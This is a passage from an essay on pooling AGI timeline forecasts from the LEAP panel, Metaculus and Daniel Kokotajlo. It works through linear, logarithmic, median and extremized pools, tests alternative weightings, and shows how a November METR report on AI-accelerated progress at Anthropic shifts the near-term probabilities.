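One option is to ask people for a forecast before and after they read a particular document. In the earlier example, three people who had read the same essay all reported 52.9%. Before reading it, each would have reported 27.3%, so the essay tripled their odds. Each person's private evidence accounts for the rise from their 20% starting point to 27.3%. Counting the essay once and each piece of private evidence once gives the correct 71.7%.

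The three might also disagree about how strong the essay's evidence is. If it multiplied their odds by 2, 3 and 4.5, a reasonable compromise is to count the geometric mean, 3, once.

This works best for new documents, because people can't reliably say what they would think if they had never read a famous essay. Researchers could show a new report to a random half of a survey's respondents before they forecast, then compare the two halves. They would still need to establish the 20% starting point and check that the private evidence really is private.

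A survey can ask people how much each piece of evidence they have already seen changed their odds. METR's pilot asked a similar question about future evaluation results. Few people keep track of why they changed their minds, so such answers are rough, but they would show whether a panel's forecasts depend mostly on one benchmark.

Surveys can also ask for the forecast a person would give without deferring to anyone. Suppose three people's own views are 10%, 20% and 60%, but the first two move halfway towards the third, who is well known. They report 35%, 40% and 60%, which average 45%, while their own views average 30%. Deferring has given the third person's view two thirds of the weight. That may be the right amount if this person knows much more than the others, but the person pooling the forecasts can decide only if she has both sets of numbers.

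Forecasts that people make without deferring to others can be less accurate individually and still produce a more accurate pool. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes experiments on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. When the researchers stopped randomly chosen users from seeing other people's forecasts, the consensus became more accurate, and in November 2015 the site began hiding other people's forecasts from everyone. An AGI survey could also hide other people's forecasts at first, then show respondents the results and ask again. This would record both their own views and how much they defer.

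## What does a pooled AGI forecast look like when worked through with 2026 data?

Pooling three forecasts from 2026 with equal weights gives a 36% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a median date in 2035. The experts on the LEAP panel put the chance by 2030 at about 6%, and Metaculus forecasters put it at about 33%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI employee who has published a full distribution, puts it at about 70%. Because these forecasts differ so much, the pooled result depends heavily on the weights.

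### Three definitions

- **LEAP:** AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each, for at most five times what human labour costs. AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has.
- **Metaculus:** A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask it, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.
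- **Kokotajlo:** "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has to sell it, and no panel has to recognise it.

LEAP's wording isn't entirely consistent. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the standard as top human performance, which is higher than the 90th percentile.

None of the three events has to come first. TED-AI requires more skill than LEAP's AGI, but a company could have it internally long before it sells a product that convinces the panel. Only the Metaculus question requires robotics, but 80,000 Hours thinks a system could meet the question's conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

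The robotics condition may not add much delay. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives a median of late 2034 for AI that could replace humans in running its own supply chain, including mining and manufacturing, and about the same median for TED-AI. The robotics condition's physical task, building a model car, is much easier than running a factory. However, Greenblatt's forecast is only one person's view.

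The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project announced in August that its authors' forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, while LEAP's experts and Metaculus forecasters were predicting what will actually happen, including any slowdown.

### Putting the forecasts on the same dates

None of these sources supplies every number the pool needs, so some have to be filled in. Each curve starts from zero at the end of 2026, so the small probability that the forecasters gave to AGI in 2026 counts as part of 2027.

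Without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's earliest figure is 20% by 2039, and a straight line from zero fills in the earlier years. The line may overstate the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the median expert doesn't expect AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks until 2030.

On another LEAP question, by contrast, the experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of agriculture, well above the 22% chance of AGI by 2040 on the curve used here. The questions differ, and the 35% is an average while the AGI figures are medians, which can hide a minority who expect AGI early.

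For Metaculus, the 25% date remains 2029, as 80,000 Hours reported in February. The median is February 2033, as of 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. An older snapshot of the question had a 75% date of December 2041. The question's 25% date has since moved about two years later, so the 75% date used here is also two years later, December 2043. After that, the curve assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, set to leave the snapshot's 1.4% for anything after 2199.

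Kokotajlo's curve has the largest gap. Another comment on the same blog quotes the August forecast for TED-AI as 23% by the end of 2027, with a median of November 2028. It also quotes a 90% date of September 2036, but that date is for a superhuman AI researcher and comes from only one variant of the model.

The right tail for TED-AI should probably be longer than that. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, thought the group's model was too confident and cut its probability of fully automated coding by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The figures below therefore put Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by 2035 at 85% and leave 5% for "2100 or later, or never". These are guesses, and a reader with access to the full curve should replace them.

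| By the end of | LEAP | Metaculus | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5% | 8% | 23% |
| 2028 | 3% | 17% | 52% |
| 2030 | 6% | 33% | 70% |
| 2035 | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 2040 | 22% | 68% | 90% |
| 2050 | 40% | 78% | 92% |
| 2065 | 60% | 83% | 93% |
| 2099 | 80% | 91% | 95% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | 9% | 5% |

### Four pooling rules

For 2030, the linear pool is (6 + 33 + 70) / 3, or 36.3%.

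The logarithmic pool uses the probability that AGI arrives in each period between the dates. For 2029–2030, LEAP gives 3%, Metaculus 16% and Kokotajlo 18%, and the cube root of their product is 9.5%. The cube roots for all nine periods add up to 73.4%, so the pooled probability for 2029–2030 is 9.5 / 73.4, or 13.0%.

The median curve is the same as the Metaculus curve because Metaculus is the middle forecast at every date, so the table below uses Metaculus's dates for the median. The dates for the other rules come from linear interpolation between the rows above.

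The extremized version adjusts the logarithmic pool period by period, with a factor of 1.2 and Laplace's rule as the baseline.

| Rule, equal weights | By 2030 | By 2040 | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 36% | 60% | 2029 | 2035 | 2059 |
| Logarithmic pool | 32% | 62% | 2029 | 2035 | 2059 |
| Median curve | 33% | 68% | 2029 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized | 39% | 71% | 2029 | 2033 | 2046 |

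The rules agree closely on the near term. All four have a 25% date in 2029, and their probabilities for 2030 differ by at most seven percentage points. This agreement is partly luck, because LEAP and Kokotajlo are on opposite sides of Metaculus, at roughly similar distances from it in log odds. The rules disagree much more about the 75% date, which is about 16 years later in the linear and logarithmic pools than in the median curve.

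The result of even mild extremizing depends heavily on the baseline. Pooling the odds for 2030 and extremizing them around 50%, with the same factor of 1.2, gives 26% instead of 39%.

The logarithmic pool is also more sensitive to how the gaps are filled. Suppose LEAP's chance of AGI by 2030 is 3% instead of 6%, with the difference moved to 2031–2035. The linear pool's chance by 2030 falls by one percentage point, but the logarithmic pool's falls from 32% to 26%. Nobody outside the Forecasting Research Institute can tell from the published medians which LEAP figure is closer, so the linear pool seems the better choice here. The sources' wide disagreement is another reason to prefer it.

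### Changing the weights

Equal weights give one person as much influence as a whole panel, while weighting by the number of respondents gives that person almost none. Metaculus has nearly 2,000 responses. For LEAP, the only headcount in the Forecasting Research Institute's post is 264, the number of experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and the latest of the surveys it compares. Those figures give Metaculus 88% of the weight, LEAP 12% and Kokotajlo 0.04%.

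This is really a decision to use Metaculus, although many of its forecasters have presumably seen the same public news.

Another option is to let the two most closely related sources, which seem to be Metaculus and Kokotajlo, share one weight. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists AI forecasts that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, made on Metaculus in earlier years. A commenter on the group's blog forecasts professionally for Metaculus. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

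One could instead pair Metaculus with LEAP. Both rely partly on experienced forecasters, most of whom have no access to unreleased models. Kokotajlo's forecast draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, although the surveys are now public.

| Linear pool | Weights (LEAP, Metaculus, Kokotajlo) | By 2030 | By 2040 | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 36% | 60% | 2029 | 2035 | 2059 |
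| By number of respondents | 12%, 88%, 0% | 30% | 63% | 2030 | 2035 | 2054 |
| Metaculus and Kokotajlo share a weight | 50%, 25%, 25% | 29% | 51% | 2030 | 2040 | 2068 |
| LEAP and Metaculus share a weight | 25%, 25%, 50% | 45% | 68% | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 |
| LEAP and Kokotajlo only | 50%, 0%, 50% | 38% | 56% | 2028 | 2036 | 2063 |

The choice of which two sources to pair affects the pooled forecast most. Switching pairs changes the chance of AGI by 2030 from 29% to 45% and the median from 2040 to 2032, while the four pooling rules differed by only seven percentage points and two years. Pairing Metaculus with Kokotajlo seems more justified, but not by enough to ignore the other pair's result.

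Another drawback of giving one person a third of the weight is that the pool moves whenever that person changes their forecast. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and by August it was November 2028. Using his January forecast instead of his August one would lower the equal-weight pool's probability of AGI by 2030 from 36% to about 30%.

Kokotajlo's forecast also combines several estimates, because the August model behind it is a weighted mixture of three methods. These extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave similar dates. But the methods share an underlying model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be.

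Past accuracy counts against the later dates, but it doesn't determine the weights either. Todd found that when company leaders expected something in six months, it typically took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Doubling, the middle of that range, can be applied to all of Kokotajlo's waiting times from August 2026. His chance of TED-AI by 2030 then falls from 70% to about 48%, and the equal-weight pool gives 29%. That correction may be too large, since Kokotajlo doesn't run an AI company and had already allowed for slower progress than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

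### Keeping only similar definitions

LEAP and Kokotajlo both forecast AI that can do non-physical work, so a pool of forecasts with similar definitions should leave out Metaculus. This hardly changes the linear pool, which gives 38% by 2030 and a median of 2036 (last row of the table). Metaculus lies between the other two forecasts, so leaving it out removes some of the probability between them, but their average is still close to the original pool.

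Even these two definitions don't fully match. If LEAP's panel took two years to recognise AGI, its curve for the technology itself would be two years earlier. That would raise LEAP's probability of AGI by 2030 from 6% to about 9%, and the pooled probability from the two sources by less than two percentage points. A difference in the level of skill required would be harder to correct for, because nobody has published forecasts for both levels.

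The assumption of no slowdown matters more. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI by five years. Kokotajlo's probability of arrival by 2030 falls from 70% to 56% (0.8 × 70%), because a five-year delay rules out arrival by then. The equal-weight pool of all three sources falls from 36% to 32%. The pooled probability of arrival by 2040 changes by less than one percentage point.

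Converting other sources' milestones to TED-AI would allow more of them to be included, but the conversion is easy to get wrong. Greenblatt's median for AI that could replace humans in AI research is early 2031, and the median for TED-AI is about 3.5 years later. Yet Greenblatt thinks the typical delay between the two milestones is only about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035.

Both figures can be right because either step might take much longer than expected, which makes the median of the total time longer than the sum of the two medians. Adding 1.75 years to the early 2031 median would put TED-AI nearly two years too early. A better method is to draw many random dates for the first milestone, add a random delay to each, and take the median of the results. Greenblatt expects a shorter delay if the first milestone comes early, so the earlier dates should get shorter delays.

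### What the November revision changes

All the figures so far predate METR's November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

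If we put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 50%, the middle of the new range, and scale down Kokotajlo's later probabilities in proportion, his forecast gives about 81% by 2030. This raises the equal-weight pool's probability by 2030 from 36% to 40%, and its probability for 2027 alone from 11% to 20%.

This update is incomplete because the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts predate the report. If they now move earlier too, the same report will move the pool further. It is also unclear how far they should move. Tadepalli objects that METR's findings don't bear on the disputed step from automated AI research to TED-AI. Mowshowitz thinks shorter timelines are right but suspects that many people are belatedly reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

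### What to report to someone worried about early arrival

The buyer should take her precaution under every pool in this example, because each gives at least a 26% chance of AGI by 2030 and her threshold is 10%. She would decline only if she relied almost entirely on LEAP, which gives 6%. Moving just over 6% of the weight from LEAP to Kokotajlo, or about 15% to Metaculus, would put her above the threshold.

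Someone with a threshold of 40% has a harder decision. The equal-weight pool is just below 40% before the November revision and almost exactly 40% afterwards. Pooling only LEAP and Metaculus gives a figure above the threshold, but pooling only Metaculus and Kokotajlo gives one well below it. This person needs to examine the reasons for the weights, since no pooling rule can determine which weights are right.

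Both would learn more from the chances of AGI by a few early dates than from a median date. The ranges in the table below show how much those chances depend on the sources and weights.

| By the end of | Lowest and highest source | Equal-weight linear pool | Other weights in the earlier table | Equal weights, after the November revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5% to 23% | 11% | 7% to 14% | 20% |
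| 2028 | 3% to 52% | 24% | 15% to 31% | 30% |
| 2030 | 6% to 70% | 36% | 29% to 45% | 40% |

The table should come with each source's definition, the date of its forecast and the guesses used to fill its gaps. The most important guesses here are LEAP's probabilities before 2039 and Kokotajlo's after 2028. Readers should also know that one source assumed no slowdown.

A pooled median of 2035 would leave out almost all of this. Someone who read it as a deadline might start preparing in 2031, but the pool gives a 36% chance that AGI will already have arrived by then. It also gives 13% to 2028 alone, compared with about 3% a year for 2031 to 2035, the period that contains the median.

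The median also moves little in response to the news that matters most for early preparation. The November revision added nine percentage points to the chance of AGI in 2027 but moved the pooled median only from 2035 to 2034. Weighting the sources by number of respondents instead of equally lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 36% to 30% but leaves the median in 2035.

A pooled forecast should also state the probability of late arrival. The equal-weight pool gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time to spare, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later than 2027. Under this pool, someone who spends everything on being ready by 2028 will probably have a problem.
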